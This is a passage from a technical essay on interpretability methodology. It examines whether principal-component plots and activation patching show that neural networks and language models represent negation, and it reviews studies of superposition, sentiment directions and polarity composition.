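A network's design can limit which linear changes to its vectors leave its output the same. Allamanis and colleagues' network rescales its vectors to length 1, and a linear change that keeps every vector at length 1 can only rotate or reflect the space, which preserves angles. The attention layers of a language model allow more changes. They compare "query" and "key" vectors by dot product, so stretching the queries and shrinking the keys to match does not change any output. Yao and colleagues conclude that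 cosines among keys, or among queries, are not determined by the function the model computes.

Yao and colleagues accept that training produced one network with one set of coordinates, and that its geometry is a fact about that network. But anyone who makes a more general claim has to show that the geometry is stable across training runs with different random starting points.

### Unrelated features stored as opposites

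When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, two unrelated features can end up in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues studied this in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

Suppose a network stores the strengths of two features, x₁ and x₂, in a single number h = x₁ − x₂. It reads x₁ as h when h is positive and x₂ as −h when h is negative, and reads each as zero otherwise. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, h is 1 and both readings are right. If both are present with strength 1, h is 0 and both readings are wrong. If the features are independent and each is present in 1% of inputs, both are present in 0.01% of inputs, or about one in 200 of those that contain either. Using one dimension instead of two therefore rarely causes an error.

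Two unrelated features, such as one for French text and one for chess notation, can share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions, and a plot would show them as opposites. With negation, a single rule should link many pairs. Repeating the training also helps distinguish the two cases, because if the features are interchangeable, the pairs that share a dimension can change from run to run.

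### Waves and mirrors from smooth data

PCA can also turn a simple ordering into a reflection. Suppose a network embeds the whole numbers from −10 to 10 in many dimensions, and each number's vector is the previous number's vector plus an independent random step. Nothing here encodes negation. Neighbouring numbers are merely close together. Yet the expected position of the number m, apart from scale and sign, is

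sin(πm/21) on PC1 and cos(2πm/21) on PC2.

PC1 accounts for about 61% of the variance and PC2 for about 15%. Replacing m by −m reverses the sine and leaves the cosine unchanged, so every number is the mirror image of its negative. The offsets from negative numbers to their positive counterparts also look fairly consistent. The offset from −3 to 3 has a cosine similarity of about 0.65 with the offset from −7 to 7, because the longer path includes every step of the shorter one.

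A principal-component plot can pair each number with its negative simply because the plotted range is centered on zero. Changing the range can reveal this. With the numbers from 0 to 20, the center of the symmetry moves to 10, and 7 is paired with 13. If the network represents sign itself, the center should stay at zero.

Kitouni and colleagues considered this danger because the number embeddings of their nuclear-physics networks form a helix. They use Shinn's term "phantom oscillations" for such artefacts and say that the signature is a separate frequency for each component, with the lowest frequency accounting for the most variance. They give two reasons to think their own components are meaningful. First, in the experiment described earlier, the networks kept most of their accuracy with only the leading components. Second, the plots contain structure that phantom oscillations would lack,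 such as a split between even and odd numbers of protons. Smoothness could not easily cause that split, since it keeps neighbouring numbers together. Their evidence for the second reason is the shape of the plots, and they give no statistic for it.

They also fitted a helix to the embeddings and changed its dimensions. Lengthening it shifted the predicted energies by a constant, much as one term in the standard physics formula does. This is better evidence than the shape alone, because a phantom oscillation would be unlikely to affect the predictions so regularly.

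### A few very large coordinates

In some language models, a few coordinates vary far more than the rest, so a PCA plot mostly shows those. Suppose 4,095 coordinates each have a variance of 1 and one has a variance of 5,000. That coordinate accounts for 5,000/9,095, or 55%, of the total variance, and PC1 is almost exactly that coordinate. If its value increases with sentence length, and each negated sentence is one word longer than its affirmative version, PC1 may seem to represent negation.

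To check whether the pattern depends on a few coordinates, a researcher can divide each coordinate by its standard deviation and repeat the PCA. Rescaling is itself a choice of coordinates, so the researcher should publish both plots.

### Components that miss what matters in new cases

PCA finds components for a particular set of inputs, and other inputs may vary in directions that the plot leaves out. Suppose a and b are at (2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0), and their negations are at (2, 3, 0) and (−2, 3, 0). Two components account for 100% of the variance of these four points. Suppose the double negations are at (2, 0, 5) and (−2, 0, 5). Projected onto the same two components, they fall on a and b, as correct double negations should, but in the full space ¬¬a is farther from a than ¬a is.

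*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the problem in trained networks. The researchers trained small language models on sequences of nested brackets of 20 types, such as ( [ ] ) { }. They tested whether the models could choose the right closing bracket for an opening bracket at least ten positions back, which requires tracking how deeply the brackets are nested. They then projected the queries and keys in the second attention layer onto a few leading directions, computed from 1,000 training sequences by singular value decomposition, and ran the simplified model.

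With four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, its predictions differed considerably from those of the original, which was still almost perfect. With eight dimensions, the simplified model did poorly at nesting depths of 11 and 12, which the original handled well even though its training data went no deeper than 10.

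Brackets at odd depths have one sign on the third principal component, and brackets at even depths have the other. This distinction is useful because a closing bracket has to match an opening bracket at the right depth, but it is coarse, and the model relies on finer information to handle new patterns. Friedman and colleagues suggest two explanations for why the leading components can miss such information: the sample used to find the components may lack some relevant variation, or a feature may matter to the model while accounting for little variance.

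They found similar gaps in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. When they reduced one attention head (a unit that selects which earlier tokens to use) to 16 dimensions, the model made the same prediction as before for 75% of repeated words in Java, but for as few as 61% in programming languages it had not seen. Java code with deeper nesting than in training showed no such gap, so simplification does not fail on every kind of new input. The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time.

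If a network keeps its accuracy with only a few components, the accuracy test of Kitouni and colleagues shows only that those components are enough for the inputs tested. A test of negation should therefore include forms left out of the PCA, such as double negations and negated compounds.

### What the viewer expects to see

Finally, the viewer must decide what an axis means. Dey and colleagues looked for meaningful directions in an image-recognition network by generating pictures for points along each component. They warn that viewers are more likely to notice changes in an attribute they already had in mind, which risks confirmation bias.

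A plot that appears to separate expressions from their negations may be showing a different attribute, because the two sets also differ in many other ways, such as the number of symbols, the length, and the truth value when all the variables are true. If a viewer would accept any of 20 independent attributes, and each has a 5% chance of lining up with an axis, the chance that at least one lines up is 64%. Colouring the points by one attribute makes the problem worse because it hides the others. A simple check is to colour the same points by each rival attribute. A stricter check is to show the plot without colours to someone who does not know the hypothesis.

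Viewers can also conclude too much from a missing axis. Dey and colleagues built an artificial set of image filters that varied in frequency, angle and phase. PCA recovered frequency and phase but not angle, whether they kept three components or six. Independent component analysis, a related method that does not require perpendicular directions, recovered all three. Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA may have missed angle because its components must be perpendicular.

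### A pattern that nobody fitted

Principal-component plots have one advantage over methods that use labels, which can separate groups even when the labels mean nothing. If we randomly label half of the earlier 100 noise vectors in 4,096 dimensions "negated", the averages of the two groups are about 12.8 apart, and each group has a standard deviation of only about 1 along the line between them. A plot along that line would show two perfectly separate groups.

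PCA does not use the labels, so it cannot fit a direction to them. If 50 of 100 vectors were labelled "negated" at random, the chance that PC1 would separate them perfectly from the other 50 is about 2 in 10²⁹. A clean split of many expressions along PC1 is therefore good evidence of some systematic difference between the two groups, though that difference may be only the presence of "not". This holds only if the researcher did not choose the expressions, the layer or the component to produce the split, because that would also be fitting to the labels.

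Researchers can also use plots to form hypotheses and test them. In NeuroSAT, the appearance of two clusters led to a method for extracting solutions. Kitouni and colleagues describe a similar case in modular addition, where earlier work had plotted a network's number embeddings as a circle. Running a grid of points in that plane through the network showed that it averaged the vectors of the two numbers and gave the answer for the slice of the circle where the average fell. Researchers still use such plots to explore language models, as in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2026).

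### What a plot should report

A reader can judge a principal-component plot of negation much better if it comes with the following:

- **The expressions:** how many there are, how the researcher chose them, and exactly how each one was written.
- **The processing:** the layer and token the vectors came from, and any averages removed or coordinates rescaled before the PCA.
- **The variance:** the share for each plotted component and for the next several, next to the shares from data with shuffled coordinates.
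- **Further components:** how well each of the first ten or so separates plain from negated expressions, since a consistent offset can fall outside the first two.
- **Raw cosines:** the cosine between each expression and its own negation in the full space, and between each expression and the negations of the others.
- **Repeated runs:** the same numbers for several trained networks. Pictures are hard to compare across runs, because components can change sign or order.
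- **Shuffled labels:** how often a random relabelling of the pairs gives an equally clean split.

*The Geometry of Logic* publishes its raw vectors, so a few lines of arithmetic were enough to settle the centring objection. But it gives only one set of vectors for ten trained networks, so readers cannot tell whether plus and minus were opposed in all ten.

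## Whether the network uses the direction

Even a carefully reported plot does not establish the last of the four claims, that the network uses the separation. Testing that claim requires interventions, which several recent studies have done for negation or for properties that negation reverses.

### What representing negation requires

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes conditions for representation that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and applies them to language models. She divides a model into an upstream part, which turns the input into a vector, and a downstream part, which turns the vector into an output. The vectors represent a property if they meet three criteria:

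- Information: the vectors carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: a vector could, at least in principle, get the property wrong for some input.

Harding includes the third criterion because representations should explain a model's failures as well as its successes. In her example, a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explains the error only if the model has a state that stands for "verb" and can occur when the word is a noun. For negation, the equivalent would be a model that treats a sentence containing "not" as affirmative because its vector for the sentence lies on the affirmative side.

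*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes the claims less general. But misrepresentation is a useful test even if it does not belong in the definition, because it predicts where the vector should lie when the model makes a mistake.

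Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four are matters of degree. Accuracy corresponds to Harding's information criterion. Coherence concerns negation, since a model that strongly believes that Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France. Uniformity requires the same decoding rule for every subject. If truth lay along one axis but its direction reversed with the subject, decoding it would take two rules.

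Herrmann and Levinstein think it is harder to test whether a model uses its representation of a belief than its representation of a grammatical feature. If a researcher changes the vector for "People" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are". The effect of changing a belief depends on what else the model is doing. In their example, someone going out in the rain asks whether to bring an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher pushes the vector for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model might recommend the newspaper. A test of negation also needs a task in which it is clear how "not" should change the model's output.

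### From the plot to the semantics

The inference from "negation is visible in the plot" to "negation is part of the network's semantics" has four steps.

1. The separation also exists in the full vectors. This is safe, because any straight line that separates the points in the plot corresponds to a flat boundary in the full space.
2. The property that separates them is negation. This depends on the controls for word, length and choice of expressions described earlier.
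3. Later layers read this property from the plotted directions. The plot has no bearing on this. If the rest of the network depends on a vector x only through the dot product w·x, and w is perpendicular to both plotted components, moving a point around the plot changes nothing.
4. Later layers do with the property what negation requires. In English, "not" makes words such as "any" and "yet" more likely to follow. A model that used its negation direction only to predict these words would be using it without handling the meaning of negation.

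### One circle, two algorithms

Even if a network uses the plotted pattern, the plot may fit more than one computation. Zhong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *The Clock and the Pizza*, with networks that place numbers on similar circles but add them by different methods. Suppose the number a lies at angle θ_a = 2πa/p. The "clock" method adds the angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b.

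The "pizza" method is the one described earlier, which averages the two numbers' vectors and takes the answer from the slice of the circle where the midpoint falls. The midpoint has coordinates

cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2) × (cos((θ_a + θ_b)/2), sin((θ_a + θ_b)/2)).

It therefore lies on a line through the centre at half the sum of the angles. Opposite slices have the same answer, because angles 180 degrees apart become equal when doubled.

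The two methods differ in how they handle a number and its negative. With p = 12, the numbers 1 and −1 lie at 30 and −30 degrees. Their midpoint is (0.87, 0), in the slice for the correct answer, 0. But 3 and −3 lie at 90 and −90 degrees, so their midpoint is the centre, which belongs to no slice. A network that averaged vectors on this circle alone could not work out 3 + (−3), though the clock method could. A second circle with frequency 2 solves the problem, because 3 and −3 both lie at (−1, 0) on it.

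A plot of the twelve numbers is the same for both methods. To tell the methods apart, a researcher has to run pairs of numbers through the network and check whether its performance depends on the difference between the two numbers.

### A model that registers "not" and still answers wrongly

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, examined both a plot and the model's answers. They wrote 162 questions in four wordings each, with an affirmative and a negated version. One pair is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Using "indeed" in place of "not" largely rules out sentence length as an explanation for any difference.

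The plot shows vectors from layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B, taken at the last token of the phrase that "not" applies to, here "amphibian", and projected onto two principal components. Affirmative vectors are blue, negated ones are red, and an arrow runs from each affirmative vector to its negated counterpart. One direction approximately separates the colours. According to the paper, this token position "intuitively best separates" the two groups, so the plot is a favourable choice among many.

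A second test did not depend on that choice. At each layer, they reduced the vectors to two principal components, fitted a linear classifier to nine-tenths of the data and tested it on the rest. The classifier was almost perfect by layer 4 of 32, so attention brings information about "not" to Y very early.

The model's answers were much worse. For each question, Zhou and colleagues compared the scores the model gave to two possible next words, such as "frog" and "dog". They also checked whether negating the affirmative prompt shifted the difference between the scores the right way.

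| Model | Affirmative prompts correct | Negated prompts correct | Preference shifts the right way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% |
| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% |

Suppose "frog" outscores "dog" by 5 points on the affirmative prompt and by 1 point on the negated one. Negation has moved the scores in the right direction, but "frog" still scores higher, so the model's answer is wrong. The shift means the model is not guessing, even though 50.5% is what guessing would give.

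These errors do not fit Harding's third criterion. The classifier detects "not" almost perfectly across the dataset, but the model gets half of the negated prompts wrong. So in most of the errors, the vector at Y encodes the "not" correctly, and something goes wrong later.

To find out where, Zhou and colleagues blocked attention at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. They let this token attend only to itself and to the first token of the text, which carries no meaningful information. Blocking attention from layer 17 onward raised Llama's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. Attention in those layers had been promoting words associated with Y, such as "frog" for "amphibian". The 67.8% is the best result over all starting layers, so it may be slightly too high.

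Blocking only a few layers around layer 14 had the opposite effect, and accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the attention outputs at the last token with those from the affirmative prompt and counted how often the model's preference reversed. The results also pointed to the middle layers.

The model therefore depends on the information attention moves to the last token around layer 14. But these interventions change attention outputs and don't move the vector at Y along the plotted direction. The experiments show that the direction carries information about "not" and that the model processes negation, but not that the model uses this direction to do so. To test that, a researcher could move the vector at "amphibian" along the direction and check whether "dog" becomes more likely relative to "frog".

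### Suppressing Y or constructing "not Y"

A model could get from "not an amphibian" to "dog" in two ways, which Zhou and colleagues call suppression and construction. In suppression, it promotes animals in general and then lowers the scores of amphibians. In construction, it forms a representation of "not Y" that favours the alternatives to Y, such as "solid" when Y is "gas".

To look for both construction and suppression, Zhou and colleagues converted each attention output at the last token in layers 10 to 18 directly into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary. Another language model then judged the ten highest-scoring words in each layer. For over 80% of examples, at least one of these words in at least one layer related to "not Y". For instance, "not in Asia" produced "America". In a similar test for suppression, words related to Y were among the lowest-scoring in over 30% of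 examples. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model does both, and that construction plays the larger part.

These rates are weak evidence that construction matters more. Far more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia", so evidence of construction is easier to find. The judge's instructions are also lenient: "remaining" counts as evidence of "not biodegradable". Each example has 9 × 10 = 90 words. If each word had an independent 2% chance of being accepted by accident, 84% of examples would contain at least one accepted word. Zhou and colleagues don't report a baseline rate for affirmative prompts.

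However, accidental matches should be about equally common in every layer, whereas both rates peak at layer 14, where the interventions had their largest effect. This is good evidence that attention in that layer carries something specific to the negated phrase, whichever process dominates.

Zhou and colleagues say their plot is compatible with the vector for "not Y" being the sum of a vector for "not" and a vector for Y, but that simple addition cannot explain how models understand negation. The problem is the same as with a shared offset in CLIP. If the model read its answer directly from such a sum, "not" would change its preference for "frog" over "dog" by the same amount for every Y. But "not an amphibian" should reduce that preference and "not a mammal" should increase it, so the model has to combine "not" with Y in some other way before it answers. The constant step in the plot may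 mark Y as negated, with the model computing the meaning of "not Y" afterwards.

### Patching along a principal component

An older study of sentiment, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023), did intervene along a principal component. It looked for a direction from negative to positive, using adjectives in simple film reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it."

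They tested each direction by patching, which means replacing part of a vector with the corresponding part from another input. If h is a vector from one review, h′ is the matching vector from a review with the opposite sentiment, and u is the direction, patching gives

h + (u·(h′ − h))u.

This changes only the position along u. The researchers then measured how far the model's preference between positive and negative words moved. A score of 0% means no change, 50% means a neutral preference, and 100% means an equally strong preference the other way. The table gives the best layer for each direction in Pythia-1.4b, a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

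| How the direction was found | Simple reviews | Real reviews | Real reviews where the preference reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised to change the output | 109.8% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Difference between the averages | 73.9% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Linear classifier | 71.1% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Difference between two cluster centres | 67.2% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| First principal component | 62.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
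| Random | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The principal component clearly affects the output more than a random direction, which does almost nothing. But it is the weakest of the five fitted directions, and on real reviews it reverses the preference less than a quarter as often as the optimised direction.

Patching along two similar directions can have quite different effects. If the output depends only on a vector's position along v, and the two reviews differ only along v, then patching along u produces a fraction (u·v)² of the full effect. In GPT-2 small, another model in the study, the cosine between the principal component and the optimised direction was 0.80, so in this simplified case patching along the principal component would lose 36% of the effect.

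The researchers chose the optimised direction for its effect on the output, which gives it an advantage. It still did best on real reviews, which they had not used to find it. Optimising two or three directions at once worked about as well on simple reviews but less well on real ones (42.8% and 35.9%). The study covers small, older models and a single property, so the same ranking may not hold for negation in newer models.

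A later version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), tests whether the model needs the direction. Removing the sentiment direction at every token reduced accuracy on real reviews from 100% to 62%, where chance is 50%.

Tigges and colleagues also found that negation can reverse a word's position along the sentiment direction. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you", the words "fail" and "doubt" start on the negative side in GPT-2 small's early layers and move to the positive side in later ones. They measured this in 27 examples:

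| Direction | Examples that changed sides | Median size of the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 96% | 107% |
| Linear classifier | 100% | 86% |
| Two cluster centres | 96% | 69% |
| Difference between the averages | 89% | 45% |
| First principal component | 78% | 44% |

The sizes are percentages of the word's initial distance from the average. They presumably describe how far the word ends up on the other side, since a total movement of less than 100% could not take it across. If so, measurements along the optimised direction suggest that negation reflects sentiment almost exactly, while those along the principal component suggest that it reverses sentiment and halves it, much as "not bad" is weaker than "good". How negation appears to work therefore depends on which direction the researcher measures. In either case, negation appears as movement along the sentiment axis rather than having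 an axis of its own.

### Copying polarity between sentences

Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (*Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, 2026) used interventions to study negation itself. They gave language models one or more assumptions and a claim, and asked whether the claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined. If the assumption is "John did not visit PlaceA", the claim "John visited PlaceA" must be false, while "John visited PlaceB" cannot be determined.

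Their hypothesis is that a model computes the answer from two quantities. Let p be the polarity of the assumption and q that of the claim, each +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. Their product, ρ = pq, is +1 if the polarities agree and −1 if they disagree. Let m be 1 if the two sentences describe the same event and 0 if they do not. The answer then depends on

r = mρ

where +1 means true, −1 means false and 0 means undetermined. Negating both sentences leaves ρ unchanged, so the two negations cancel. The hypothesis covers only simple sentences. It makes "John visited PlaceA" undetermined given "No one visited PlaceA", when it should be false.

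Doan and colleagues tested seven open-weight models and analysed two that did well, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. For each quantity, they used the same kind of optimisation as Tigges and colleagues to look for a set of 64 directions that would transfer its value from one prompt to another. They then checked whether patching these directions, first at the end of the claim and then just before the answer, changed the model's answer as the hypothesis predicts.

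| Quantity copied | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, before answer | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, before answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the claim | 88.1% | 13.3% | 77.0% | 52.4% |
| Polarity of the assumption | 70.2% | 15.3% | 68.3% | 41.7% |
| Agreement in polarity, ρ | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Same event, m | 90.7% | 62.9% | 88.4% | 68.9% |

Each figure is the lowest score across several controls. One control copies the claim's polarity from a prompt where both polarities are reversed. The two prompts have the same answer, but copying only the claim's polarity should reverse the original prompt's answer. If the directions held the other prompt's answer instead of the claim's polarity, copying them would leave the original answer unchanged, and the model would fail the control.

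The results suggest that a model first represents the polarity of each sentence in a pair, and later mainly whether the two polarities agree. A plot of vectors taken just before the answer could therefore show a pair of plain sentences close to a pair of negated ones, even if the model handles negation correctly.

The near-perfect scores for ρ are less informative than they look. When both sentences describe the same event, the correct answer is always "true" if they agree and "false" if they disagree. The directions for ρ may therefore represent the model's decision rather than ρ itself, and Doan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish the two.

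The directions for ρ also failed to transfer between prompts with matching events and prompts without them. When the researchers copied ρ from a non-matching prompt with the opposite value, the answer reversed more than 99% of the time, as predicted. When the value was the same, the answer should have stayed the same but did so in only 0.1% to 13.5% of cases. Training may have caused this, because it included non-matching prompts with the opposite ρ but none with the same ρ, and so rewarded directions that reverse the answer whenever the source does not match.

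Copying m and ρ together gave better evidence that the two quantities interact. Doan and colleagues started with prompts whose answer was "undetermined" and tried to change it to "true" or "false". In Qwen3-8B, copying both produced "true" in 98.5% of cases and "false" in 92.3%, while copying only one never worked in more than 2.8%. In Phi-4 Mini, copying both produced "true" in 92.3% of cases and "false" in 62.8%. However, ρ again came from non-matching prompts, so this does not establish that the copied directions mean the same thing in both settings.

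The directions for ρ transferred well to other wordings. Those found with "did not" worked at least 98.3% of the time when copied to prompts with five other forms, including "failed to", which has no negation word. This is expected if these directions hold the decision. The directions for each sentence's own polarity, which are closer to a negation direction, transferred less well. With "failed to", the score for the claim's polarity at the end of the claim fell to 66.9% in Qwen3-8B and 59.9% in Phi-4 Mini.

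Transfer to natural sentences from MNLI, a standard collection of inference problems, depended on where the researchers patched. Copying the opposite ρ just before the answer reversed the preference between "true" and "false" in 91.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 84.6% for Phi-4 Mini. Copying it at the end of the claim reversed the preference in only 41.4% and 62.0% of cases. The directions that appear to encode the decision therefore transfer well, while those found earlier in the computation seem more closely tied to the artificial sentences.

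### When patching misleads

Patching is stronger evidence than a plot because patching a direction changes the network's output only if the rest of the network responds to that direction. But during patching, a network can respond to a direction it does not normally use, a problem Makelov, Lange and colleagues described in 2023.

Suppose a network represents a plain expression as (1, 0, 1) and a negated one as (−1, 0, −1), and computes its output as twice the second coordinate plus the third. The output is 1 for plain expressions and −1 for negated ones. The first coordinate changes sign with negation but has no effect on the output. Since the second is always 0, the third alone determines the output.

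The next patch is along u = (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the first two coordinates. The two vectors differ by (−2, 0, −2), so patching the plain expression adds (−1, −1, 0) and gives (0, −1, 1). The output is then 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, exactly the output for a negated expression, although in normal use the output depends on neither of the coordinates that the patch changed. The patch works because u includes both the first coordinate, which differs with negation, and the second, which affects the output when changed.

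Doan and colleagues also replaced the patched part of a vector with that of a randomly chosen example. Performance fell much more than when they did the same along random directions, which they take as evidence that the model depends on the part they found. But this test would not detect the problem in the example, because the output would follow the randomly chosen expression.

Checking whether patching produces unusual vectors is not enough either. Neither (0, −1, 1) nor (1, 0, −1) occurs normally, yet the second results from patching the third coordinate, which the network does use. Wu, Geiger and colleagues dispute Makelov and colleagues' argument in a published reply. The debate is relevant to Doan and colleagues' results, which rely on the same kind of patching. Doan and colleagues respond by testing specific rival interpretations of the directions they found, and do not claim to have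 identified a unique variable.

A further check is to split the patched direction into components and test whether each one varies with negation when the network runs normally, and whether changing it alone affects the output. In the example, only the third coordinate passes both tests.
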